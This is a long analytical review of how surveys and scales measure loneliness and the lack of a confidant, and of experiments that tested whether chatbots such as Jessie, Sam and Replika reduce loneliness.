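News reports often treat figures on friendship as if they measured confiding. *Men, Women and Social Connections* (Goddard and Parker, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 6,204 American adults, found that 18% had no close friends. YouGov's *Friendship and Loneliness* (2026) found 17% in a smaller sample drawn from volunteers. Pew told people not to count family, so a retired man who confides in his brother but has no other close friends would be among the 18%, although he isn't emotionally isolated. Questions about friendship can also miss people who have no confidant. A woman might describe two members of her choir as close friends but confide in neither.

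Pew also asked where people would turn if they needed emotional support. About three-quarters said they would be extremely or very likely to turn to a spouse or partner, 48% to their mother, 46% to a friend and only 5% to online communities. This is closer to a question about confidants, but respondents rated each likely source separately. A person may rate nobody as "very likely" and still have someone to turn to in an emergency.

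The latest national figures on social contact and loneliness don't show how many people lack a confidant. RAND's *Social Connection in America*, which presents the 2026 round of the survey that Holt-Lunstad's team began, reports that almost 70% of adults get together with people they care about no more than once or twice a month. Four in ten report moderate to severe loneliness.

In Pew's survey, men and women were equally likely to say they would turn to a partner for support, and about equally likely to be lonely. But 54% of women would turn to a friend, compared with 38% of men, and men were also less likely to turn to their mother or another relative. If men have fewer other people to rely on, a survey taken while their partners are alive and well will not show their risk of being left without support.

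The Swedish research that defined emotional isolation found a similar but starker pattern. Helgason and colleagues studied men aged 50 to 80, including men with prostate cancer. About one in five had no one to confide in, and most of the others confided only in their partner. Comparisons with the American 4% require caution because the Swedish participants were older and all male, many were ill, and the questions were different. Men with cancer also know better than most people whether they have a confidant, because they have recently needed one.

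A death or divorce would leave the men who confided only in a partner with no confidant. Illness can have the same effect less visibly. For example, a husband may stop telling his wife how frightened he is because she is frightened too.

### What lacking a confidant predicts

The classic study of whether confidants matter more than contacts is *Interaction and Adaptation*, by Marjorie Lowenthal and Clayton Haven (1968). They interviewed 280 people aged 60 and over in San Francisco and asked whether they confided in anyone in particular. People with a confidant were no more likely to be depressed if they had cut back on their social life, while those without one were far more likely to be depressed even if they had been seeing more of others. Recently widowed people with a confidant had higher morale than married people without one. However, having a confidant made little difference to people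 who were seriously ill.

This is almost a direct test of whether contacts can make up for a missing confidant, and it found that they did not. Its weakness is that depression also affects relationships. A depressed woman may stop confiding in her friend, or may describe the friendship as less close than it is. Lowenthal and Haven asked about confidants and morale in the same period of people's lives, so they could not tell whether low morale or the lack of a confidant came first.

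George Brown and Tirril Harris took more care over timing in *Social Origins of Depression* (1978), a study of women in Camberwell, south London. In long interviews, they dated the events of the past year and the onset of any depression. Among women who had been through a severe event or a major long-term difficulty, 10% of those with a close, confiding relationship with a husband or boyfriend became depressed, compared with 32% of those without one. Among women with no such trouble, depression was rare whether or not they had such a relationship. This suggests that a confidant protects against depression mainly when something goes wrong.

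Still, women in Camberwell who lacked a confiding partner may have differed from the others in money, housing or temperament, and a woman who has become depressed may remember her marriage more bleakly. The comparison also grouped women who confided in a sister with women who confided in nobody, so the 32% doesn't measure emotional isolation.

Using deaths as the outcome avoids part of the problem, because they aren't self-reported. *Loneliness, Living Alone, and All-Cause Mortality* (O'Súilleabháin, Gallagher and Steptoe, 2019) followed 413 old people in Berlin for 19 years and measured emotional and social loneliness separately. Among those who lived alone, each extra standard deviation of emotional loneliness was associated with about a 19% higher risk of death. Social loneliness did not predict death, and neither kind did among people who lived with others. The result fits Weiss's view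 that these are different conditions. But the sample was small, the link appeared in only one subgroup, and failing health can make people lonely. Emotional loneliness also isn't the same as having no confidant.

Contacts still matter for health. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues cite research in which social isolation was associated with a 32% higher risk of early death and loneliness with a 14% higher risk. Isolation, the stronger predictor, can be measured by how often someone sees other people. People with regular contacts often have someone to notice that they look ill or drive them to hospital, even if they never confide in anyone. Someone who kept a confidant by phone but gave up all other contacts might be content and still be at greater risk.

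Together, these studies give fair evidence that having a confidant protects people's mental health in hard times, and weaker evidence that it lengthens their lives. None of them assigned confidants at random, so they don't show that giving someone a confidant would have the same effect.

### Confiding in people one isn't close to

The sociologist Mario Small has challenged the assumption that people confide in those closest to them. In 2013 he surveyed more than 2,000 Americans online. As Lee and Bearman summarize his results, half of the respondents discussed important matters with somebody who wasn't important to them, and almost half of the people who were important to them were not among those they discussed such matters with. Small concluded that the people someone discusses important matters with are partly people they are close to, partly people who know about the subject and partly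 people who happen to be around.

Suppose a woman in the school's finance office, whom Ruth hardly knows, had breast cancer three years ago. Ruth might tell her about the lump before telling her own sister, who is harder to tell because she loves Ruth more. The woman knows what a biopsy is like, and she won't burst into tears or ring Ruth's mother.

Such a woman would count as a confidant, because the definition requires only that Ruth can tell her private or troubling things. Small's finding therefore does not undermine the distinction between contacts and confidants, but it makes close friendship a poor measure of it. It also makes Ruth's search in the car park less conclusive, because she scrolled through her phone thinking about who was close enough, and the woman from finance may not have been listed there.

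The strength of the challenge depends on what people were discussing. In 2004 Peter Bearman and Paolo Parigi published a study of what Americans had in mind when they said they had discussed important matters. One topic was the cloning of headless frogs, and McPherson and colleagues mention that another was getting a haircut. If such topics count as important matters, half of Small's respondents may have been chatting with colleagues about things any colleague could hear. But one topic in Small's own survey was a husband's affair with the respondent's sister, so at least some of the conversations were very private.

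People differ in what they count as an "important matter", which can distort the GSS figures in both directions. Someone who names three people may have discussed nothing more personal than the news with any of them, while someone with a trusted friend may name nobody because nothing seemed important enough to mention in the past six months. McPherson and colleagues reply that people tend to name those they routinely talk to, whatever the exact wording, and that the general shape of the network is much the same under different readings of the question. This is a reasonable defense of using the figures to describe Americans on average, but it helps less in deciding whether a particular person has anyone to confide in.

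If Small is right, contacts and confidants are also less separate than the four-position grid suggests. People find some of their confidants among acquaintances who happen to know about the problem or be nearby. A chatbot can also discuss biopsies and is always available, so it may be more of a substitute for the woman by the photocopier than for Ruth's sister.

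## What loneliness and network questionnaires measure

The survey questions about confidants come mostly from sociology. Psychologists who study loneliness usually use scales, which are sets of short statements or questions, called items, and add up the item scores. A single total makes it easy to compare people or follow them over time, but it can hide whether someone lacks company or a confidant, because two people can get the same total from different answers.

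### The UCLA scale

The most widely used loneliness scale comes from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022) reviewed the eight most common loneliness scales and found that 64% of the studies in their database had used this one. The full version has 20 items. People rate how often each item applies to them, from never to often. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80.

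Maes and colleagues sorted every item by the kind of loneliness it concerned. They classed seven as emotional, such as having no one to turn to or not being really known by anyone, and eleven as social, such as lacking companionship or not sharing the interests of the people nearby. They thought the other two, one of which is about being outgoing, don't measure loneliness at all.

This mix affects the total score. Someone who gives the loneliest possible answer to all seven emotional items and the least lonely answer to the other thirteen scores 7 × 4 + 13 × 1 = 41, about a third of the way up the scale. Someone who gives the loneliest answers only to the eleven social items scores 53. Real people's answers don't divide this neatly, but a person who lacks company will tend to score higher than a person who lacks closeness.

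Many large surveys use a three-item version, the UCLA-3, which asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Each answer scores from 1 ("hardly ever") to 3 ("often"), so totals run from 3 to 9. According to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*, earlier research found a correlation of 0.82 between the short and full versions, which means the short version accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in full scores.

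Maes and colleagues coded all three items in the short version as social, and none covers whether the respondent has anyone to turn to or confide in. Ruth has her choir, her walking group and her colleagues, so she could truthfully answer "hardly ever" to all three and get the best possible score. After the diagnosis, she might admit to feeling isolated some of the time, which would raise her score by only one point.

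The companionship item also doesn't require the companion to be human. If the man who has moved to a new city starts chatting with a bot every evening, he may say he lacks companionship less often. His score would then improve even though he had gained neither a contact nor a confidant.

### The De Jong Gierveld scale and its labels

A six-item scale by the Dutch researchers Jenny de Jong Gierveld and Theo van Tilburg looks more suitable, because it has separate parts for emotional and social loneliness. People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no" to six statements and get a point for each answer that suggests loneliness, including every "more or less". Under the manual from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, a total of 2 or more counts as lonely. But when Maes and colleagues compared the items with definitions of the two kinds of loneliness, they disagreed with the official label for every item.

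| Statement, in paraphrase | Official label | Coding by Maes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| I feel a general emptiness | Emotional | Not loneliness |
| I miss having people around me | Emotional | Social |
| I often feel rejected | Emotional | Social |
| I have plenty of people to rely on when I have problems | Social | Emotional |
| There are many people I trust completely | Social | Emotional |
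| There are enough people I feel close to | Social | Emotional |

On the Wednesday before her diagnosis, Ruth might not feel empty or rejected, and she certainly doesn't miss having people around. But she might hesitate over all three statements about trust and closeness. She would then score 0 out of 3 for emotional loneliness and 3 out of 3 for social loneliness. A researcher who relied on those labels would wrongly conclude that she needs more social contact.

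The official labels can be defended. Emptiness is a plausible sign of missing one special person, even if it can have other causes. Sorting items also takes judgement, and the three students who helped Maes and colleagues do it did not always agree. But researchers don't use the labels consistently. *Loneliness and Satisfaction with Life among Nursing Students* and *Positive Orientation and Feelings of Loneliness among Polish Students* both used an 11-item version of the scale and swapped the labels. A report that "emotional loneliness" fell on this scale could therefore mean that people felt less empty and rejected, or that they had more people to trust. Readers can only tell which by checking which items the researchers added up.

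The statements about trust also refer to large numbers of people. The retired man who tells his brother everything has one person he trusts completely, so he can't say that he has many. *Social, Emotional, and Existential Loneliness* (van Tilburg, 2020) analysed answers from 1,316 Dutch people aged 61 to 101. On the statement about trusting "many people" completely, 26% gave an answer that counted as lonely, compared with 6% on a similar statement about having people to trust and rely on. The second statement came up in a separate interview about a month later, with more answers to choose from, which may explain part of the gap, but many of the 26% probably do have somebody they can trust and rely on.

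The 11-item version includes a statement that is closer to confiding, about always having someone to talk to about day-to-day problems. The six-item version omits it. Even that statement is easy to agree with, since the Dutch original refers to *little* everyday problems. Ruth could agree with it because she can discuss a broken photocopier with half the people she knows.

Scores on the longer version do reflect confiding to some extent. The manual from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam compares several Dutch research projects. People who named their partner as their main confidant and called the relationship very intimate averaged about 2 points out of 11. Those with a less close relationship with their partner averaged between 2.8 and 3.4, and those without a partner between 3.2 and 4.1. People with a confiding partner therefore scored about one point lower than those with a less intimate one.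 A difference of that size can be seen in the average of hundreds of people but is little use for judging any one of them. The manual forbids using the scale to decide whether a particular person is lonely unless someone first shows that it can do this.

### Naming the relationship, or just asking

The Social and Emotional Loneliness Scale for Adults (SELSA) follows Weiss more closely. It has 37 statements, each with seven possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and gives separate scores for romantic, family and social loneliness. The widower who tells his sister everything can therefore score as lonely for a partner but not for family.

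The SELSA works less well for a single woman whose one confidant is an old friend. She may score as romantically lonely, and also as lonely for family if her relatives are distant. Her friend counts mainly towards the social score, but Maes and colleagues found that only 3 of the 14 social items concern emotional closeness. Studies can also be hard to compare because two 15-item versions of the SELSA, with different items, are in common use.

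In the studies that Maes and colleagues combined, UCLA scores correlated more strongly with the SELSA's measure of social loneliness (0.58) than with its measures of family (0.34) and romantic loneliness (0.31). A trial that relied on the UCLA scale could easily miss a change in how close people felt to their partners or relatives.

The simplest method is to ask people whether they feel lonely. This takes seconds and lets them decide what the word means. But some people are ashamed to say yes, and the results depend heavily on the wording and setting. Van Tilburg's first interview included three such questions, which classified between 19% and 25% of participants as lonely. The second included two, which classified about 10% as lonely. *Does unemployment lead to greater levels of loneliness?* reports that the UK's Office for National Statistics regards using a direct question together with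 a scale as the gold standard.

Direct questions also seem to capture emotional loneliness better than social loneliness. In van Tilburg's data, answers to the direct questions correlated at 0.70 with the "emotional" part of the De Jong Gierveld scale and at 0.48 with the "social" part. He concluded that the emotional items come closest to what people mean when they call themselves lonely. Those items are mostly about emptiness, rejection and missing company, while the social items are about having people to trust and lean on. So when people say they aren't lonely, they may be telling researchers more about whether they miss company than whether they have anyone to turn to. Phrasing could explain part of the gap between the two correlations, because the direct questions and the emotional items all describe something unpleasant, while the social items describe something good.

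### Counting people on the Lubben scale

The Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many people someone has in their social network, not how they feel about it. Lubben, Blozik and colleagues (2006), in *Performance of an Abbreviated Version of the Lubben Social Network Scale*, tested the six-item version on older people living at home. They classed 20% of participants in Hamburg, 15% in London and 11% in the Swiss town of Solothurn as at risk of social isolation.

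Three of the items concern relatives and three concern friends. Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale* gives the wording and the scoring. Answers from zero to two people score one point per person, three or four people score 3, five to eight score 4, and nine or more score 5. A total below 12 out of 30 signals a risk of isolation. As *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains, such a total means an average of fewer than two people per question, which leaves little backup if one of them is unavailable.

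Here are two invented people. Person A is in roughly Ruth's position, and Person B knows very few people but confides in all of them.

| Question | Person A | Points | Person B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives seen or heard from at least monthly | 9 or more | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Relatives one can talk to about private matters | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Relatives one could call on for help | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
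| Friends seen or heard from at least monthly | 9 or more | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Friends one can talk to about private matters | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Friends one could call on for help | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **12** | | **9** |

The scale flags Person B as isolated but not Person A, who has no confidant. Scoring the two halves separately doesn't flag Person A either. In the University of Miami's scoring guide, a score below 6 on either half is a sign of marginal ties, and Person A scores exactly 6 on both. Person B scores 6 for family but only 3 for friends.

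Person A's score of 12 is right at the cut-off, which some researchers set differently. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* counts 12 as isolated, which would flag both people. But no cut-off can fix the underlying problem. If Person A could call on all those relatives and friends for help, the total would rise to 20 without a single confidant, while the retired man with the devoted brother would score 3.

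Flagging Person B is reasonable given the scale's purpose, because someone with only three people in their life would have one left if one died and another moved away. However, a healthy total score does not show that a person has someone to confide in.

The two items about private matters avoid this error if researchers report them separately. They are worded almost the same as the question Holt-Lunstad's team asked about close relationships. *Social network characteristics, self-management behavior, and the mediating role of self-efficacy* already describes the scale as measuring three networks: the people someone is in touch with, those who would help and those who are confidants. Someone who scores zero on both private-matters items has no confidant among relatives or friends, but may still confide in a priest, a therapist or a coworker.

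Another questionnaire, a 12-item measure of social support available from Carnegie Mellon University, includes a statement about having no one to share one's most private worries and fears with, which is close to the definition of emotional isolation. But other items cover finding company for a film or help with chores, so someone without a confidant can still have a high total, as on the Lubben scale.

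### Whether emotional and social loneliness separate

If Weiss was right, people's answers should show two kinds of loneliness that can vary independently. In 1984 Daniel Russell and colleagues found that the two had something in common but were different experiences. DiTommaso and Spinner re-examined the question with 241 university students in *Social and emotional loneliness* (1997) and also concluded that the two were distinct.

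Later studies mostly rely on factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Van Tilburg found that a model with several factors, including emotional and social loneliness, fitted his data much better than a model with only one. But every emotional item on the De Jong Gierveld scale is a complaint and every social item is a positive statement, so the items would also fall into two groups if people tended to agree with whatever they read or were reluctant to complain. The UCLA scale has a similar problem. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* notes that researchers had found several different structures in it, and that the wording of the items was later found to have confounded them. *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales* cites studies on both sides of the dispute over whether the De Jong Gierveld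 scale measures one thing or two.

Another test of the distinction, less dependent on wording, is whether emotional and social loneliness go with different circumstances. In van Tilburg's data, people who lived with a partner scored lower on both, but the link was stronger for emotional loneliness (−0.42) than for social loneliness (−0.29). People with larger networks also scored lower on both, with a slightly stronger link for social loneliness (−0.35) than for emotional loneliness (−0.28). Weiss would have predicted this pattern, but the differences are modest, and van Tilburg concluded that the kinds of loneliness did not have clearly distinct antecedents.

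Maes and colleagues combined the published correlations between the parts of each scale. The lower the correlation, the more separate the parts.

| Questionnaire | Parts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| De Jong Gierveld | "Emotional" and "social" | 0.47 |
| SELSA | Romantic and social | 0.29 |
| SELSA | Family and social | 0.38 |
| SELSA | Romantic and family | 0.22 |
| Relational Provisions Loneliness Questionnaire (for children) | Closeness to a friend and belonging among peers | 0.50 |
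| The same | Closeness to a relative and belonging in the family | 0.77 |

The SELSA seems to provide the best support for Weiss, but its parts cover different relationships as well as different kinds of loneliness. The children's questionnaire avoids this problem by measuring closeness and belonging within the same set of relationships, and almost all of its items match their labels. The correlations between closeness and belonging are higher there, though each comes from only two or three studies. So some of the separation in the SELSA probably arises because a person can have a bad marriage and good friends, not because closeness and company are unrelated.

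The SELSA's romantic and family parts are both supposed to measure emotional loneliness, yet they correlate less with each other than either does with the social part. Missing a partner and missing a close family therefore seem to be different problems. But for emotional isolation, it doesn't matter which relationship the confidant comes from. A researcher has to ask whether the person has a confidant at all, which neither the romantic score nor the family score shows.

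The two kinds of loneliness overlap, but not enough for a study to use one as a substitute for the other. With a correlation of 0.47, either score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

### Loneliness now and loneliness that lasts

Loneliness also varies in how long it lasts. Perlman and Peplau describe three types that the psychologist Jeffrey Young distinguished. Transient loneliness is a brief mood, situational loneliness follows a change such as a divorce, a death or a move, and chronic loneliness means going without satisfying relationships for two years or more. Perlman and Peplau cite a study in which temporarily lonely people communicated their feelings better than chronically lonely people. Perhaps years of loneliness make it harder to confide, or people who find it hard to confide stay lonely.

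*The Missing Measure of Loneliness* describes transient loneliness as protective but links chronic loneliness to depression, suicidal behaviour and other serious risks. A chatbot that helps someone through a bad evening is worthwhile, but that help is not evidence that it can end chronic loneliness.

The common scales don't measure how long a person has been lonely, so a man widowed last month and a man who has been lonely for a decade can get the same score. The scales also differ in the period they cover. On the UCLA scale, people rate how often they have certain feelings. The English instructions for the De Jong Gierveld scale refer to how people feel *now*, while the Dutch ones refer to how they have been *lately*.

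Scores on the UCLA scale are fairly stable. Across five studies in which people filled it in twice within a month, Maes and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores, so people who were lonelier than others the first time usually still were the second time. This doesn't mean the scale would miss a real improvement, since the correlation would be the same if everyone's score fell by the same amount.

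Suppose Ruth rates how lonely she feels "right now" from 0 to 100, before and after her hour with ChatGPT, and her rating falls from 80 to 50. The next day she fills in the 20-item UCLA scale. She may feel a little better known, which improves one answer, and therefore her total, by one point out of a possible 60. Most of the other items are about things that an hour of typing can't change, such as whether she has much in common with the people around her. On the Lubben scale, her answers about private matters are still zero. These results are compatible because the 0 to 100 rating measures her mood, the UCLA scale measures her general view of her relationships, and the Lubben answers measure whether she has a confidant.

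Chance also affects a single rating more than a long scale, where one careless answer barely changes the total. If Ruth's rating fell by only five points, the change might be due to chance. An average fall of five points across a thousand people could be reliable, but it would still only show a change in mood.

The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. Imagine that Ruth starts skipping choir to talk to a chatbot. Each evening she reports feeling less lonely after the chat than before it. After three months, she feels less a part of any group and shares fewer interests with those around her, so her UCLA score gets worse. A study that only compared her loneliness before and after each chat would record an improvement every time.

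Change over months is hard to measure because people may come to read the same items differently. In a Canadian study that Maes and colleagues describe, the UCLA scale failed a test of whether its items kept the same meaning over just two weeks. The six-item De Jong Gierveld scale passed a similar test over nine years in the Netherlands, so it is safer for tracking change, provided that researchers ignore the labels and report which answers changed.

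Loneliness scores can also depend on how a survey is conducted. One comparison in the De Jong Gierveld manual found an average score of 3.4 out of 11 by post, 2.7 by telephone and 2.6 in face-to-face interviews. If a company had its users fill in the questionnaire on their phones and compared them with a national sample interviewed at home, its users might therefore appear lonelier even if the two groups were equally lonely.

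## Experiments that give people a chatbot to talk to

The main experiments in which researchers gave people a chatbot to talk to lasted from 15 minutes to four weeks, and the longer ones had worse results. People felt less lonely straight after a conversation. After two or three weeks of daily conversations, they were about as lonely as people who did something else, and in the largest experiment, which lasted four weeks, they ended up lonelier. None of the researchers counted confidants, so the experiments are better tests of whether a chatbot relieves the feeling of loneliness than of whether it helps someone in Ruth's position.

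### Fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) reports the best-known short experiments. It starts with app reviews, where loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from the rest. These figures don't show that Replika made anyone less lonely, since lonely people may like such apps whether or not the apps help.

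For the first experiment, in April 2023, the researchers recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some spent 15 minutes chatting with "Jessie", a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device. A fifth group also chatted with Jessie, but the researchers had told them she was a person. Only 37% of this group believed it, and the results below leave out the rest. Before and after, everyone rated statements from the three-item UCLA scale, such as "I feel left out", according to how they felt at that moment. Scores run up to 100, and higher scores mean more loneliness.

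| How people spent the 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with the chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the chatbot, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, after a chat with either another participant or the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube. But the chatbot matched only a 15-minute text chat with a stranger from the same website. The evidence that it worked better than YouTube is weaker. The researchers tested each group's change separately, and the fall after YouTube just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Comparing the falls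 in the chatbot and YouTube groups directly, using the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance could explain the difference.

The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of these people had probably just found one question confusing, and including them did not change the conclusions.

Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help. On a measure that combined loneliness with feeling connected, where lower scores are better, they predicted an average of 43.6 after the chat but reported 34.5. They were also too pessimistic about YouTube, but not about talking to a person. Some lonely people may therefore never try a chatbot that could give them brief relief, although this was more likely in 2023 than it is now.

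With before-and-after ratings, the first question may draw attention to loneliness, and people may then report an improvement because they can tell that someone is looking for one. To check this, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had talked to a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, convert units and correct grammar. This gap of 0.40 SD shows that the repeated question did not create the effect. Annoyance at a chatbot that refuses to chat might have widened the gap, but in a separate experiment the same limited chatbot left loneliness almost unchanged.

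### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that Jessie helped because it made people feel heard, meaning they sensed that it understood, accepted and cared about what they said. They tested this idea on 1,381 people with three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. Jessie was instructed to be caring and friendly. The second chatbot was a formal assistant that would discuss any topic but gave no emotional replies. The third was the chatbot that could only handle arithmetic, units and grammar.

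| Chatbot | Fall in loneliness, in points | Feeling heard, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jessie | 8.7 | 71 |
| Formal assistant | 2.1 | 25 |
| Limited chatbot | −0.5 (a slight rise) | 12 |

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Jessie reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the formal assistant did, and they attributed about 6 of those points to feeling heard. How competent the chatbot seemed, for example at keeping track of the conversation, had a smaller effect. Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy would predict this.

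The experiment is strong evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. It is weaker evidence that the warm chatbot did so by making people feel heard. People rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, and someone in a better mood may have given more favorable answers on both. The chatbots also differed in more than warmth. Every message from the formal assistant carried a notice that an AI system had generated it. While waiting for a reply, its users saw a message that it was processing their request, whereas users of the warm chatbot saw "Jessie is writing".

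The formal assistant is also a poor stand-in for ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers had told it to avoid personal interaction. A general assistant would normally reply to Ruth's news with some sympathy, so her hour with ChatGPT would probably be more like a session with Jessie.

### The same words with a different label

The notices on the assistant's messages may have mattered, because people value a reply less when they think AI wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak showed this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) by varying both who wrote a reply and who the recipient believed had written it. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found the AI's replies more supportive than humans' replies, but felt more heard when they believed a human had replied. The two effects roughly cancelled out,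 so when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by the human.

A larger project by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues supports the same conclusion. According to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, they ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who found a reply more supportive and caring when they thought a person had written it, even if AI had.

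In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as more empathic when the label named a human author than when it named an AI (0.27 SD). They rated advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI no higher than advice labelled as AI alone. If Ruth could tell that her sister had asked ChatGPT to polish her message, it might therefore seem much less warm to her, even though her sister meant every word.

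*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that earlier experimenters had usually assigned people to a human or an AI, whereas in ordinary life people decide for themselves where to look for sympathy. When participants in this newer research could choose, they tended to choose a human, although they rated the AI's replies more highly. Both results can hold because a rating reflects how good the reply is, while a choice may also reflect whether anyone took the trouble to write it. But Ruth in the car park doesn't have that choice, because she can't think of a human she would be willing to tell.

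The label may matter less in a longer conversation. *Third-party evaluators* also describes an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell somewhat more among people who took Jessie for a human than among those who knew Jessie was an AI (9.9 points against 6.8). But only 32 people were fooled, and they may have had better conversations to begin with.

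The label alone can't explain why relief fails to last. People in the 15-minute experiments mostly knew that Jessie was a chatbot and still felt less lonely.

### A week

In April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for seven days, while a comparison group only reported its loneliness once a day. By then Jessie ran on GPT-4 and could refer to earlier conversations. The results cover the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the comparison group who completed all seven days.

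The chatbot group felt less lonely after each day's session. Their average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (0.20 SD). The fall was largest on the first day and about the same on each later day, so people did not seem to tire of Jessie within a week. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the comparison group (23% against 14%). Those who disliked the chatbot may have been the first to leave, but including the dropouts gave similar results.

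It is unclear whether the daily relief added up over the week. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group, but it also fell by about 1.4 points a day in the comparison group, so the decline does not seem to have depended on talking to Jessie. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions as a caring check-in. People may also give milder answers to a question they have already answered six times.

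The chatbot group's loneliness scores after a session were lower than the comparison group's daily scores, significantly so on four of the seven days. This comparison favours the chatbot, because the chatbot group had just finished a friendly conversation, while the comparison group might have been doing anything. Using the chatbot group's scores from before each day's session would be a fairer test of lasting benefit. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works, says that loneliness eased "at least for a short time", and the week-long experiment doesn't justify a stronger claim.

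### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a journal

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with another person over a longer period. They recruited 296 university students in their first semester, when many had just left their friends and families behind. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student every day. Another group texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to be an ideal friend, with a memory of earlier chats and instructions to listen, validate feelings and check in. A third group wrote one sentence a day about what they had done. All the students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the experiment and on day 15.

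Only the students who had texted a person became significantly less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the fall at about 9%, compared with about 2% for both Sam and the journal. Sam did help with something. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after writing in the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the University of British Columbia's account of the research. Li calls the chatbot a "digital painkiller" in an interview with Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

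The researchers had expected Sam to do about as well as a student, and a lack of sympathy does not explain why it didn't. They had a GPT model rate some 2,000 daily conversations, and it rated Sam considerably more empathetic and engaged than the human partners. But the students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests, much as Weiss did, that people need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but a fellow student differs from a chatbot in many other ways. For example, she is homesick too, might be in the next lecture, and can invite people to a games night.

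Confidants may still matter more than contacts, even though a contact chosen at random was enough to reduce loneliness in this experiment. These students had just lost most of their everyday company, and the UCLA scale gives more weight to company, so one new acquaintance could make a visible difference to their scores. Ruth has dozens of acquaintances and would gain little from another. The man who has moved to a new city and speaks only to cashiers is much more like these students, and the experiment suggests that he should look for people to text rather than a better chatbot.

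Some of the fellow students may also have become confidants. The researchers asked the pairs to send at least one meaningful message a day, more than a greeting, and a student may find it easier to confide in someone who is also struggling with a silent roommate than in an old friend at home. Mario Small found that people often confide in whoever happens to be around and knows about the problem. But ratings of empathy and engagement don't show how private the conversations were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students gained company, a confidant or both.

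About a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students assigned to the chatbot, Sam. In the journal group, 3% kept writing.

Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, objects that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Even a minute face to face could make someone more trusting, or more embarrassed not to reply, so the experiment doesn't show that texting a complete stranger would work as well. An experiment that paired students entirely online could settle this. The meeting can't explain why Sam did no better than journaling, though, because the journal group hadn't met a partner either.

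Petrova also notes that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. That left less room for improvement, but it can't explain why one group improved and another didn't. It is a better reason to be cautious about applying the results to lonelier people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, says that students have many chances to meet others and that chatbots might be more valuable to people who don't, such as some elderly adults.

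### Three weeks with Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, used a commercial companion instead of a purpose-built one. They recruited 183 adults online, and 155 finished. Half chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the other half played word games such as Wordle. The researchers checked daily screenshots, and participants in both groups kept to their task more than six days a week.

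Participants filled in the 20-item UCLA scale and a social health scale, which had statements such as "I feel I belong in my community", four times during the study. The two groups did not differ significantly on either scale. However, with fewer than 80 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more. Replika could therefore have made people somewhat more or less lonely without the researchers detecting it.

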